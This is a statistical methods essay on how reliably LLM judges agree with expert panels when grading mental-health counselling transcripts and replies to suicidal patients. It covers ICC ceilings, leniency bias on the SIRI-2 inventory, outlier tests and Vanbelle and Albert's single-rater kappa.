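A reliability of 0.69 means that if nine other experts of the same kind graded the transcripts, their averages would correlate with the first panel's at roughly 0.7, so the mean is fairly stable. This doesn't show that the experts agree, because a single expert's reliability is still 0.20, and averaging over enough raters produces a high ICC from any positive one. On change talk, the grades for each counsellor's sessions had a standard deviation between 0.76 and 0.97, which is large on a five-point scale.

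The experts' agreement also seems to come almost entirely from the lower grades they gave one counsellor. On change talk, they gave the minimally instructed counsellor an average of 2.54 and each of the other two 3.42. If six transcripts were graded 2.54 and twelve 3.42, the variance between transcripts would be 0.18. The ICC implies a total between-transcript variance of about 0.19, which is 0.20 times the variance of single grades (roughly 0.94). So the panel reliably found that one counsellor was worse, but there's little sign that it could rank the other twelve sessions.

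The way the experts were blinded may have strengthened this contrast. They saw the labels Moon, Star and Sun instead of the counsellors' names, but each label always referred to the same counsellor. Twelve of the fifteen experts graded transcripts from more than one client, so they could have carried an impression of "Star" from one client to the next.

### The ceiling on a model's correlation with the panel

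A panel's own noise limits how well any model can appear to match it. Let *t* be the average grade that an unlimited number of such experts would give a transcript, *x* the average from the panel actually recruited, and *r* the reliability of *x*, which is the variance of *t* divided by the variance of *x*. If a model's errors are unrelated to the panel's, its score *m* covaries with *x* only through *t*, and therefore

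correlation of *m* with *x* = (correlation of *m* with *t*) × √*r*

A model that reproduced *t* perfectly would have a correlation of 1 with it, so the most we can expect against the panel is √*r*. For change talk that is √0.20 = 0.45 against one expert, 0.83 against the mean of nine and 0.89 against the mean of fifteen, so the same perfect model would look much better in a study with more experts. A correlation of 0.75 with the mean of nine experts is much better than it looks, because the most we can expect is 0.83. For softening sustain talk the maximum is 0.47, so even a perfect model would seem to perform poorly.

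The ceiling of 0.45 applies when a different expert grades each transcript. If one expert grades them all, differences in strictness between experts no longer lower the correlation, so the consistency ICC applies instead. We can estimate it from the standard error of the difference between two counsellors' averages on change talk, which is 0.125 with 54 grades each. The residual variance is at most 0.125² × 54 / 2 = 0.42, so the consistency ICC is at least 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.42) = 0.31, and the ceiling is about 0.56. With only 18 transcripts, an observed correlation can also exceed the ceiling by chance.

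Kiuchi and colleagues measure alignment as the distance between the average of a model's three runs and the panel's average. Panel noise therefore sets a minimum on the expected distance, instead of a maximum. On change talk, the variance not due to differences between transcripts is about 0.75 for a single grade and 0.083 for the mean of nine, which gives the mean a standard deviation of 0.29. If the errors are roughly normal, a perfect model would still miss the panel's average by 0.23 on a typical transcript. Claude Opus 4.8 missed it by 0.25. On partnership, the minimum is again about 0.23 and Opus 4.8 missed by 0.21, so on both scales it was about as close to the panel as this panel can measure.

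### A model's consistency with itself

On change talk, the ICC was between 0.85 and 0.96 for a single model run, much higher than the 0.20 for a single expert, but the two figures measure different things. When the raters are repeated runs of one model, the variance between items is the variance in that model's own average scores. It includes everything the model responds to systematically, whether or not an expert would care about it. For example, a model that scored transcripts by their length would have a run-to-run ICC of 1.

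The Partnership ratings show how little a model's consistency with itself has to do with its closeness to the panel's average. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most consistent model, at 0.95, but it was also the furthest from the panel's average, missing it by 0.92 points on a typical transcript. Opus 4.8 was the least consistent, at 0.90, and came closest to the average.

On overall quality, three of the models reversed the panel's ordering of GPT-4-turbo with the minimal instruction and with the detailed procedure. The experts gave the minimal version an average of 2.39 and the detailed version 3.22. GPT-5.5 gave them 4.61 and 4.14, and Fable 5 gave them 4.44 and 3.97. Opus 4.8 also scored the minimal version slightly higher. The run-to-run ICCs of these three models were between 0.72 and 0.82, so more runs would not have changed the order. This reversal is a worse problem than the leniency that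 the average differences suggest, because subtracting a constant from a model's scores can't correct it.

The rubric may be partly responsible. The models rated overall quality using a prompt about the counsellor's attitudes, which reserved the top score for a counsellor who is consistently accepting and plainly believes in the client's strengths. In the translated examples, the minimally instructed counsellor fits that description well because it spends much of the session on praise and encouragement. The experts objected to its early advice and generic encouragement. Kiuchi and colleagues also found that the models, in their stated reasons, often gave credit for a respectful tone and orderly structure despite limited emotional depth.

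Low self-consistency limits how closely a model's ratings can match anyone else's. When both the model's and the panel's ratings are noisy, the ceiling on their correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For sustain talk, one run of Opus 4.8 has a reliability of 0.33 and the nine-expert mean has a reliability of 0.22, so the ceiling is 0.27. Averaging more runs would raise it, but only to 0.47, because the panel's ratings would still be noisy.

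Run-to-run ICCs also depend on how much a model's scores vary between transcripts. On overall quality, Gemini gave Claude 3 Opus a 5 in all 18 scores, and its averages for the other two counsellors were 4.72 and 4.92. With so little variation between transcripts, its ICC of 0.51 doesn't mean that it scored erratically. GPT-5.5's ICC on empathy was 0.92, yet it gave a 4 in all 36 scores for the two counsellors that followed the procedure. Like the panel, it separated these two from the third counsellor, but its scores can't be used to rank their twelve sessions.

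### Averaging over conversations instead of experts

Kiuchi and colleagues averaged each transcript's grades over experts to make them steadier. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues had three experts with psychiatric training and four model judges grade chatbots' answers to 1,000 requests for mental health support on seven attributes. They then averaged each chatbot's grades over all the conversations, which also makes the grades steadier, before computing an ICC. The items in the ICC are therefore nine chatbots, and the coefficient measures whether a judge and the experts rank those chatbots alike, not whether they agree about any particular answer.

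The correlation between two raters can be much lower for single answers than for system averages. Suppose that the systems' true averages have a variance of 0.1, and that the expert's and the judge's grades for each answer also include unrelated deviations, each with a variance of 0.9. Their grades for single answers then correlate at 0.10. Averaging over 1,000 conversations reduces the variance of the deviations from 0.9 to 0.0009, so their averages for the systems correlate at 0.99.

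Badawi and colleagues' data show a milder version. For informativeness, the judge Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a consistency ICC of 0.92, and its average is only 0.10 below the experts'. But its mean squared error is 0.83, or a typical gap of about 0.9 points. The published averages for individual systems differ by less than half a point, so most of that error must come from single answers. Some of it will be noise in the experts' own grades. The researchers report a reviewing time of 5 to 10 minutes per conversation and 80 to 170 hours in total, which is enough for one pass through the 1,000 conversations. Most answers therefore probably have only one expert's grade, which limits how closely any judge can agree with the experts.

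A judge with a high system-level ICC is useful for choosing between chatbots, but it may not catch individual bad answers. Badawi and colleagues treat a high ICC with a narrow interval as a sign of performance "suitable for clinical use", which doesn't follow if the clinical use is to catch those answers.

A judge can also rank systems correctly but grade them higher or lower than the experts do. On empathy, the four judges' consistency ICCs were between 0.84 and 0.91, but their absolute-agreement ICCs were 0.29 to 0.50, because their average grades were 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts'.

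The judges did worst on safety and relevance, with consistency ICCs from 0.26 to 0.73. Badawi and colleagues suggest that these attributes may need expertise that the models lack. Another possible reason is that the nine chatbots they list barely differed on safety. An ICC falls when the rated items are alike, and the experts' average scores ranged from 4.46 to 4.96 for safety, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. The estimates are also imprecise because there are so few systems. For example, the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on safety runs from 0.33 to 0.96.

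### When a model agrees with the mean more than the experts agree with each other

Comparing a model's agreement with the experts' mean rating to the experts' agreement with each other can mislead. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had two clinically trained raters and two model judges grade 60 chatbot replies to people in distress for three behaviours: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own account of who or what was to blame. On endorsement, the two experts' weighted kappa was 0.40, while the models reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' mean. Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the models outperforming the experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

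A fairer comparison is with a third expert of the same kind, graded against the mean of the first two. We can estimate how well that expert would agree with the mean because weighted kappa with squared weights behaves like an ICC. If *r* is the agreement between two experts, Spearman–Brown gives the reliability of their mean as 2*r* / (1 + *r*), and the third expert's agreement with that mean should be about √(*r* × 2*r* / (1 + *r*)).

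| Behaviour | Two experts with each other | Third expert with their mean (estimated) | Two models with their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67, 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71, 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63, 0.65 |

On reframing, one model scores 0.71, which is above the experts' 0.69 but below the 0.75 expected of a third expert. On soothing, both models are clearly below a third expert.

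On endorsement, averaging explains only part of the gap. It raises the benchmark from 0.40 to 0.48, and the models are still well above that. Their ratings may track the experts' shared view with fewer individual quirks than an expert's would, which helps predict the mean but isn't the same as better clinical judgement. The remaining gap may also be chance, since the 95% interval for the experts' kappa runs from 0.04 to 0.64, and at its upper end a third expert would reach 0.71, more than either model.

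## Language models rate replies to suicidal patients against an expert mean

Chi and colleagues had to recruit two raters to produce an average for comparison with their models, but some tests for clinicians come with published expert averages. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) gave three language models one such test, from 1997, which asks people to grade replies to suicidal patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades correlated at 0.96 with the average grades of a panel of suicidologists (specialists in suicide and its prevention). Yet it graded 39 of the 48 replies (81%) as more appropriate than the experts did.

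### The inventory and its score

The revised Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2) consists of 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. For example, one patient doubts that anyone cares whether they are alive. In one reply, the clinician says the patient sounds isolated. In the other, the clinician asks why the patient thinks nobody cares any more. Test-takers rate each of the 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate).

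The score is the sum of the distances between the person's grades and the experts' mean grades, so lower is better. *The efficacy of the “Talk-to-Me” suicide prevention and mental health education program*, a trial with university students, specifies that these distances are absolute, so grading one reply too high doesn't cancel out grading another too low. Dividing the score by 48 gives the average distance per reply. The master's-level counsellors in the original 1997 study scored 54.7 before training and 41.0 after, so their average distance fell from 1.14 grades to 0.85.

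No one can score 0 on a single attempt, because the experts' means are mostly fractions and the grades are whole numbers. If four experts give a reply a 2 and three give it a 3, the mean is 2.43 and the nearest grade is 0.43 away. McBain and colleagues put the lowest possible score at 12.90, which is 0.27 per reply. Rounding alone would produce about that much, because the distance to the nearest whole number averages 0.25 when the fractions are evenly spread.

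Neimeyer and Bonnelle, who published SIRI-2, recruited the panel. McBain and colleagues didn't know how long its members had practised, and they don't state the panel's size, which matters for one of their tests.

### Three models from July 2024

Three members of the research team each gave the models only the inventory's original instructions and items. They finished in July 2024, so the results apply to models that their developers have since replaced several times.

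| | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade (standard deviation) | 0.67 (2.41) | 0.41 (2.51) | 0.53 (1.73) |
| Correlation with the experts' means | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Lin's coefficient (recomputed) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Average leniency, in grades | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Replies graded above the experts' mean | 40 of 48 | 39 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| SIRI-2 score | 45.7 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
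| Share of the score from grading too high (recomputed) | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| Replies beyond 1.96 panel standard deviations | 9 of 47 | 5 of 47 | 17 of 47 |

The experts' mean grades averaged −0.20, with a standard deviation of 2.22. All three models were more lenient than the experts on average, and none of the 95% intervals for average leniency comes near zero. McBain and colleagues had expected the models to differ from the experts, but not consistently in one direction.

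Claude scored better than any of the 21 human groups listed in the study, including counsellors who had just finished training. The comparisons for the other two models depend on which human group one picks. McBain and colleagues liken ChatGPT to master's-level counsellors and Gemini to untrained school staff, but Gemini's score of 54.5 is almost identical to that of the master's-level counsellors before training.

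Gemini was also less consistent: its three runs correlated with each other at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.98 for ChatGPT and 0.99 for Claude. If its correlation of 0.81 with the experts was calculated from the average of its runs, a single run would correlate with the experts at about 0.73.

A good score shows that a model can judge replies, but not that it can write good ones. McBain and colleagues make this point, and *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal users, repeats it.

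### How a high coefficient hides the leniency

The correlation couldn't have revealed the leniency, but Lin's concordance coefficient takes it into account. For Claude it is

2 × 0.96 × 2.22 × 2.51 / (2.22² + 2.51² + 0.61²) = 10.70 / 11.60 = 0.92

The leniency adds only 0.37 to the denominator, and without it the coefficient would be 0.95. Both values would be "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. If Claude's correlation and spread stayed the same, its average leniency could rise to almost one and a half grades before the coefficient fell to 0.80.

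The leniency has little effect because the replies differ so much. The experts' means have a standard deviation of 2.22, compared with 2 for grades spread evenly from −3 to +3, so many of the replies must be clearly good or clearly bad. High coefficients are easy to reach on such a set. Suppose the experts' means were spread evenly from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3. A rater who could only tell good replies from bad ones, and gave every reply either 2 or −2, would correlate with those means at 0.96, the same as Claude.

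A developer grading a chatbot's replies will probably have a more uniform set. If the experts' means for those replies had a standard deviation of 0.8 and ChatGPT made the same errors, Lin's coefficient for ChatGPT would fall from 0.87 to 0.45, although its average leniency would still be 0.86 grades.

That is one reason to report the bias in units of grades. Another is that readers can compare it with the familiar effect of training, which brought the counsellors 0.29 grades per reply closer to the experts. The models' leniency is two to three times that.

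The bias also shows how much of a model's score comes from grading replies too high. Claude's distances from the experts add up to 36.65. Its average leniency of 0.608 over 48 replies means that its overestimates add up to 29.2 more than its underestimates. The overestimates therefore total 32.9 and the underestimates 3.7, so 90% of Claude's score comes from grading replies too high.

Later readers may never learn of the bias if only the coefficient is reported. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, including this one. Its abstract reports correlations with expert clinicians of up to 0.96, which matches Claude's result, but the review mentions the upward bias only in a table of individual studies. The abstract also wrongly describes these correlations as being "in suicide risk assessment",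 when the models were grading clinicians' replies, not assessing anyone's risk.

The published intervals for the bias account for the limited number of replies but treat the experts' means as fixed, even though a different panel might have been more lenient. The reference grades are also nearly thirty years old, so some of the difference could reflect changes in what clinicians consider a good reply.

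### Leniency on good and bad replies

A model's average bias can hide whether it overrates good replies or bad ones. Overrating a good reply does little harm, but overrating a bad one may let it reach a suicidal patient. The published figures don't give the bias separately for good and bad replies, but they are enough to fit a straight line that predicts each model's grade from the experts' mean.

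| Experts' mean | ChatGPT-4o: predicted grade (leniency) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.15 (+0.85) | −1.54 (+0.46) | −0.61 (+1.39) |
| +2 | 2.89 (+0.89) | 2.80 (+0.80) | 1.92 (−0.08) |

Claude and Gemini are similarly lenient on average, by 0.61 and 0.73 grades. But on replies that the experts would grade −2, Gemini is about three times as lenient as Claude. Gemini's grades are compressed towards the middle of the scale, so it overrates bad replies and gives good ones about the right grade. A straight line is a rough summary, especially near the ends of the scale, but the difference between the models is too large to be due to that alone.

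The distinction also determines whether a correction would work. ChatGPT is about equally lenient with good and bad replies, so subtracting 0.86 from all its grades should help. If its differences from the experts are roughly normally distributed, its score would fall from 45.7 to about 34. Subtracting 0.73 from Gemini's grades would lower its score only to about 50, because the good replies would get grades too low. A developer would have to check either correction on new replies that experts had graded.

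### Outliers against a small panel

McBain and colleagues also looked for unusual individual grades. For each reply, they subtracted the experts' mean grade from the model's grade and divided by the standard deviation of the experts' grades. They called the model's grade an outlier if this z-score was above 1.96 or below −1.96. The method rightly lets the model's grade differ more from the mean on replies the experts disagreed about.

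The limit of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 5% of values lie more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. It would be correct if the panel's mean and standard deviation were those of all suicidologists. With a small panel, both are estimates, so an ordinary expert who wasn't on the panel will exceed the limit more than 5% of the time.

If the panel has seven members and experts' grades for a reply are normally distributed with variance σ², the difference between a new expert's grade and the panel's mean has variance σ² + σ²/7 = 8σ²/7. Dividing the z-score by √(8/7) = 1.069 therefore gives a value that follows the t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal distribution because the standard deviation comes from only seven grades. The limit of 1.96 becomes 1.96 / 1.069 = 1.83, and 11.6% of values from that t distribution lie above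 1.83 or below −1.83.

So an eighth expert would be an outlier on about 12% of replies, or five or six of 47. Claude was an outlier on five and ChatGPT on nine. An eighth expert would be an outlier on nine or more about 9% of the time if the replies were independent, and probably more often in practice, because a strict or lenient expert will be off in the same direction on many replies. Only Gemini's 17 is clearly more than we'd expect from an expert. To keep an eighth expert's outlier rate at 5%, the limit would have to be 2.62 instead of 1.96.

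The expected rate would be 15% with five experts and 9% with ten, so a study that uses this method should report the size of its panel.

Whole-number grades cause a further problem. If six of seven experts grade a reply −3 and the other grades it −2, the mean is −2.86 and the standard deviation is 0.38. A model that grades the reply −2 has a z-score of 2.27 and counts as an outlier, although one expert gave the same grade. If four experts grade a reply −2 and three grade it 2, the standard deviation is 2.14, and no grade a model could give is far enough from the mean to count as an outlier.

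McBain and colleagues had to leave one reply out of the test because all the experts gave it the same grade. The standard deviation of those grades is zero, and a z-score would require dividing by it. The test therefore omits the reply for which a different grade from a model would be easiest to call a mistake. The SIRI-2 score includes this reply, since it uses distances in grades.

Counting outliers is also a poor way to detect leniency, because a model that graded every reply one panel standard deviation too high would have none. Claude's average z-score, apparently ignoring direction, was 1.01. An eighth expert's would be about 0.98 under the same assumptions as before, so Claude was about as far from the panel as such an expert, but its grades were nearly all too high.

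An individual expert can be lenient too, but a service that employs several can expect their leniency and strictness to partly cancel out. If one model grades everything, the same leniency applies to every reply.

Some researchers use z-scores for the total score too. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Virtual Simulation to Train Nursing Students*, a trial that used a French version of the inventory, added up the absolute z-scores. An error of one grade then counts four times as much on a reply where the panel's standard deviation is 0.5 as on one where it is 2. It makes sense to penalise errors more where experts agree, but with a small panel some of that agreement is due to chance. The standard deviation of seven grades can easily be half or one and a half times the true value.

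### Later models and the limits of the test

MachineWisdomAI's *Benchmarking Language Models for Clinical Safety*, a public collection of code and results, covers nine models. The newest are Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Each model graded the replies ten times under each combination of three prompts and two randomness settings. Scores ranged from 84.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with a minimal prompt to 19.5 for Claude Opus 4 with a detailed one.

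On average, the detailed prompt lowered the score from 50.2 to 41.0. This improvement is about two thirds as large as the counsellors' improvement from training, so the scores McBain and colleagues obtained with the bare instructions may understate what their models could do. The prompt can therefore also change how models rank.

MachineWisdomAI gives 32.5 as the baseline for the expert panel. This is presumably the average score of the panel's own members. If so, it is a little too demanding for a model, because each member's grades are part of the mean and pull it towards them. For a panel of seven, the variance of a member's distance from the mean is 6σ²/7, compared with 8σ²/7 for an outsider. An eighth expert would therefore score about 32.5 × √(8/6) = 37.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 36.7 is close to that, which agrees with the count of outliers.

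Claude Opus 4's 19.5 is far better than an expert's score, but as with Chi and colleagues' models, being close to an average doesn't make it a better judge than an expert. Under the same assumptions, a model that knew the average grade all suicidologists would give each reply, and rounded it to the nearest whole number, would still score about 17, because the means of a seven-expert panel differ from those of the whole profession. A model that scored lower would mostly be matching the peculiarities of a few experts from the 1990s. MachineWisdomAI also concludes that the test can no longer distinguish between the best models, and calls for harder tests.

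A model could also get such a score if its training data included the replies, or even the experts' grades. This is possible because the inventory has been in print since 1997.

All nine models, including Claude Opus 4, graded the replies that experts considered inappropriate more favourably than the experts did. Opus 4's score of 19.5 only loosely limits the size of this bias. The score corresponds to an average distance of 0.41 grades from the experts over all 48 replies. If half the replies were inappropriate and all of Opus 4's errors were on those, it could be overrating them by an average of 0.81 grades, slightly less than ChatGPT-4o's average leniency of 0.86 in 2024.

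## A student against eleven experts: a kappa for one rater and a group

McBain and colleagues could compare models with an expert mean because the inventory has a seven-point scale. When experts choose between categories, evaluators usually replace the mean with a consensus label, which hides how divided the panel was. In *Agreement Between an Isolated Rater and a Group of Raters*, Vanbelle and Albert propose a kappa-type coefficient that compares one rater with a whole panel without a consensus label. They used it to score 39 trainee doctors against 11 experts, and the trainees' average coefficient was 0.61. With a consensus label, the average was 0.49 or 0.66, depending on the rule for forming the label.

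### Three earlier measures

In 1971 Light published a statistic for comparing several raters jointly with a gold standard, based on how often each rater matches that standard. Vanbelle and Albert object that the calculations are tedious, that nobody has extended them beyond three raters, and that the result doesn't measure how strongly the raters and the standard agree.

Williams' index (1976) divides the average agreement between the single rater and each panel member by the average agreement between pairs of panel members. A value of 1 means that the single rater agrees with the panel as often as its members agree with each other. In the invented table, the model agrees with the clinicians in 67% of comparisons and the clinicians agree with each other in 52%, so the index is 1.29.

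The index does not correct for chance. As in the earlier example, two experts who each flag 10 of 100 answers, with five in common, agree on 90. A model that never flags anything also agrees with each expert on 90, so its index is 1, and it would appear to fit in with the panel perfectly.

Schouten's 1982 index does correct for chance. It averages the observed agreement between the single rater and each panel member, does the same for chance agreement, and puts the two averages into the usual kappa formula. The never-flagging model scores 0. Schouten wanted to find clusters of like-minded raters, so it makes sense that the index reaches 1 only if everyone agrees. This is a drawback when scoring one outsider, who cannot score 1 if the panel members disagree with each other.

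### Replacing 1 with the attainable maximum

Vanbelle and Albert keep Schouten's numerator and change the denominator. To show how, we reduce the invented table to two grades, "safe" and "not safe" (borderline or unsafe).

| Chatbot answer | Share of clinicians choosing "not safe" | Model | Share agreeing with the model | Largest share any grade could match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sleep tips | 0.2 | safe | 0.8 | 0.8 |
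| 2. Overdose amount declined | 0.4 | safe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3. Self-harm, no service named | 0.6 | not safe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4. Maximum painkiller dose | 1 | not safe | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Halved antidepressant | 1 | not safe | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Lethal dose | 1 | not safe | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.67 not safe | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Let *pᵢ* be the share of the panel that calls item *i* "not safe", and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the single rater does so and 0 otherwise. The share of the panel that agrees with the rater on that item is *pᵢyᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*)(1 − *yᵢ*). The average of this share over all items is the observed agreement, here 0.83.

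Chance agreement comes from the overall shares, as in Cohen's kappa: 0.70 × 0.67 + 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.57.

The single rater has to choose one grade per item, so agreement on an item can't exceed the larger of *pᵢ* and 1 − *pᵢ*. The average of these larger shares is the attainable maximum, which takes the place of 1 in the denominator:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (attainable maximum − chance agreement)

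The model's grade matches the majority's on all six answers, so its observed agreement equals the maximum and the coefficient is 1. Schouten's index for the same grades is (0.83 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.62. If the panel has only one member, the maximum is 1 and both coefficients reduce to Cohen's kappa.

With more than two grades, the maximum agreement for an item is the share of raters who chose its most common grade. Vanbelle illustrates this with 12 raters, a five-point scale and three items. The single rater's grades match those of 7, 5 and 3 of the 12, while 7, 6 and 5 raters chose the most common grades. The observed agreement is 15/36 and the maximum is 18/36. With a chance agreement of 0.20, the coefficient is 0.72 (0.73 in the thesis, which rounds earlier). Using a consensus label gives only 0.14, because the second item then counts as a complete miss, although five raters chose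 the same grade as the single rater and only six chose the most common one. Schouten's index is 0.27 and Williams' is 1.16.

### Weights change which grade is best

The weighted form works like weighted kappa, with a weight *w* of 1 for an exact match and smaller weights for larger differences. If *pᵢₖ* is the share of the panel giving item *i* grade *k*, a rater who gives the item grade *j* scores the sum of *wⱼₖpᵢₖ* over all grades *k*. The maximum for the item is the largest such sum for any grade *j*. Chance agreement uses the same weights.

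When disagreements are weighted, the best grade may no longer be the panel's most common one. With squared weights, a rater's penalty is proportional to the average squared distance from the panel's grades, so the best grade is the one nearest the panel's mean. With linear weights, the best grade is the panel's median.

On the full three-grade table, the model scores 0.91 without weights. It loses points only on the reply to the user who self-harms, which it graded 2. One clinician agreed, and the other four split evenly between 1 and 3. With squared weights, 2 is the best possible grade for that reply, and the model scores 0.96. It now loses points on the refusal to state an overdose amount, which it graded 1, as did three of the five clinicians. The panel's mean grade there is 1.6, so a 2 would have scored higher.

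Squared weights therefore suit a panel whose members differ in strictness along one scale. They are harder to justify if the clinicians hold two incompatible standards, because they give the best score to a compromise that hardly any of the clinicians would defend.

### Two worked datasets

The first dataset comes from a 1974 quality check on syphilis tests. Three reference laboratories and one participating laboratory each classified 28 specimens as non-reactive, borderline or reactive. In the second dataset, 39 doctors training in general practice at the University of Liège took a 34-question script concordance test. Each question describes an ambiguous case and a possible diagnosis or plan, then adds new information. The doctor rates on a five-point scale how far the information strengthens or weakens that diagnosis or plan. Eleven experts answered the same questions. The questions are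 meant to be unclear even to experts, so the panel's answers are the only answer key.

| Method | Syphilis: squared weights / no weights | Script test: mean of 39 trainees (range) | Questions dropped | Rank of trainee 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanbelle and Albert | 0.79 / 0.55 | 0.61 (0.37 to 0.84) | 0 | 16th |
| Consensus: most common grade | 0.76 / 0.42 | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.72) | 2 | 10th |
| Consensus: at least 50% of experts | not reported | 0.66 (0.23 to 0.82) | 12 | 20th |
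| Schouten | 0.73 / 0.46 | 0.44 (0.26 to 0.58) | 0 | 9th |

The three reference laboratories agreed completely on 21 specimens, split two to one on five and gave three different results on two. The maximum unweighted agreement with them is therefore (21 + 5 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 28 = 0.89. The last two specimens have no consensus label, so an analysis based on consensus can't use them. Vanbelle also scored an imaginary laboratory that reported "borderline" for those two specimens and the most common result for the rest. It scored 1 on the new coefficient and 0.94 on Schouten's index.

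The participant's errors all went in the same direction, despite its fairly high score of 0.79. In 34.5% of its comparisons with a reference laboratory it reported a more reactive result, and it never reported a less reactive one. The reference laboratories called 42% of specimens non-reactive, and the participant only 14%. The coefficient doesn't show this bias, as with the language models' leniency on SIRI-2.

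On the script test, the two consensus rules give averages of 0.49 and 0.66 for the same trainees. The 50% rule drops the 12 questions on which the experts were most divided, leaving those on which their opinion is clearest. Vanbelle and Albert cite a stricter medical study, which required 80% of the panel to agree and discarded every patient for whom they didn't. In the invented table, that rule would discard three of the six answers: the refusal to state an overdose amount, the reply to the user who self-harms and the advice to halve an antidepressant. The model would have a perfect kappa on the other three, and a reader might never learn about the disputed answers.

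The ranks mattered because the faculty wanted to select the best trainees. Trainee 39 ranked ninth by Schouten's index and sixteenth by the new coefficient, although the two have the same numerator. The new coefficient equals Schouten's index multiplied by (1 − chance) / (maximum − chance). The maximum is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, but the multiplier grows with a trainee's chance agreement. With squared weights, chance agreement tends to be highest for trainees who keep to the middle of the scale, so the new coefficient raises their scores more than those of trainees who use the extremes. Trainee 39 presumably used the extremes more than most.

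The trainees' 0.61 isn't comparable with the experts' own intraclass correlation of 0.22, because the formula behind the 0.22 counts only exact matches, while the trainees' coefficient also gives credit for near misses and uses a lowered maximum. A fair benchmark would score each expert against the other ten with the same coefficient, but Vanbelle and Albert don't report one.

### What counts as perfect agreement

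For two grades, Vanbelle and Albert define perfect agreement as the single rater and the panel using each grade equally often overall, with the rater's grades correlating at 1 with the panel's shares. A rater's grades take only two values, so the correlation can reach 1 only if the panel's shares also take two values, one for all the items the rater flags and another for all the rest. A panel that splits 80 to 20 on every item could satisfy this. Real panels agree on some items and divide on others, so under this definition a single rater can never agree perfectly with them.

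The formula for actual data is less strict. In the two-grade version of the invented table, the clinicians' shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and their correlation with the model's grades is 0.88. The model also gives the grade "not safe" slightly less often than the clinicians do. It meets neither condition, yet its coefficient is 1, because the formula requires only that the model give each item its most common grade.

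The coefficient removes the penalty for disagreement within the panel but does not reward a model for reproducing it. If a second model answered at random, choosing "not safe" for each reply exactly as often as the clinicians did, its ratings over many runs would match the panel's spread. But a single run would have an expected agreement of 0.79 and a chance agreement of about 0.58, which gives a coefficient of (0.79 − 0.58) / (0.83 − 0.58), or about 0.82 using unrounded values. The model that always follows the majority scores higher, although its ratings don't show which replies divided the clinicians.

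A coefficient for two groups reverses that order. Vanbelle and Albert (2009), in *Agreement Between Two Independent Groups of Raters*, define perfect agreement between two panels as equal shares for every grade on every item. An evaluator could treat repeated runs of a model as the second panel. The model that reproduces the clinicians' shares would then score 1. The one that always follows the majority would score 0.62, because its runs never differ and theirs do. (With squared weights the requirement is looser, and two panels score 1 if their grades have the same mean and variance on each item.)

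When the second group has only one member, Vanbelle and Albert's two-group coefficient does not reduce to their single-rater coefficient. The maximum in its formula becomes 1, which gives Schouten's index instead. An evaluator with one run of a model therefore has to choose between Schouten's index and the single-rater coefficient, and the choice determines whether disagreement among the experts lowers the model's score.

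The two-group paper also shows how easily weights cause confusion. It compares all 39 trainees with the 11 experts and reports a coefficient of 0.72, or 0.35 by Schouten's index, which seems to conflict with the average of 0.44 for single trainees. The paper states that it used squared weights, but its observed agreement of 0.80 and chance agreement of 0.69 match its cross-tabulation only with linear weights. Squared weights give an observed agreement of 0.91, a chance agreement of 0.84 and a Schouten index of about 0.45.

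Panda, Paranjpe and Gore (2018), in *Measuring Intergroup Agreement and Disagreement*, propose other measures for two groups and favour one partly because it had the smallest standard error on 20 invented items. But that measure divides each set of differences between the groups by its own size, so doubling every difference doesn't increase the measured disagreement. Another of their measures multiplies the agreement within each group by the agreement in the combined group and takes the cube root, which again lowers the score when the panel is divided.

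### The maximum depends on the size of the panel

Only a rater who knows how this particular panel voted can reach the attainable maximum. In a small panel, part of each majority is due to chance. If three experts choose their grades by tossing coins, the majority averages 75% of the panel, and with eleven experts it averages 62%, but no outsider could expect to match more than half of the grades in either case.

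Suppose that 60% of a profession would flag any given answer in one half of a set, and 40% would flag any given answer in the other half. An outsider does best by siding with the profession's majority every time, which gives an agreement of 0.60 with a randomly chosen expert, compared with 0.50 by chance. With a panel of three experts, the highest agreement any rater could reach averages 0.76, so the outsider would score about 0.10 / 0.26 = 0.38. With eleven experts, that maximum falls to 0.65 and the outsider's score rises to about 0.68. The score gets close to 1 only when the panel is very large.

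A model's coefficient against three clinicians is therefore not comparable with its coefficient against eleven, even if the clinicians come from the same profession and grade the same answers. The problem is worst on items that divide the profession almost evenly, which is where the coefficient is most needed. Publishing the maximum and Schouten's index alongside the coefficient would at least show readers how much of the score comes from the smaller denominator.

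### A corrected alpha on a crisis line

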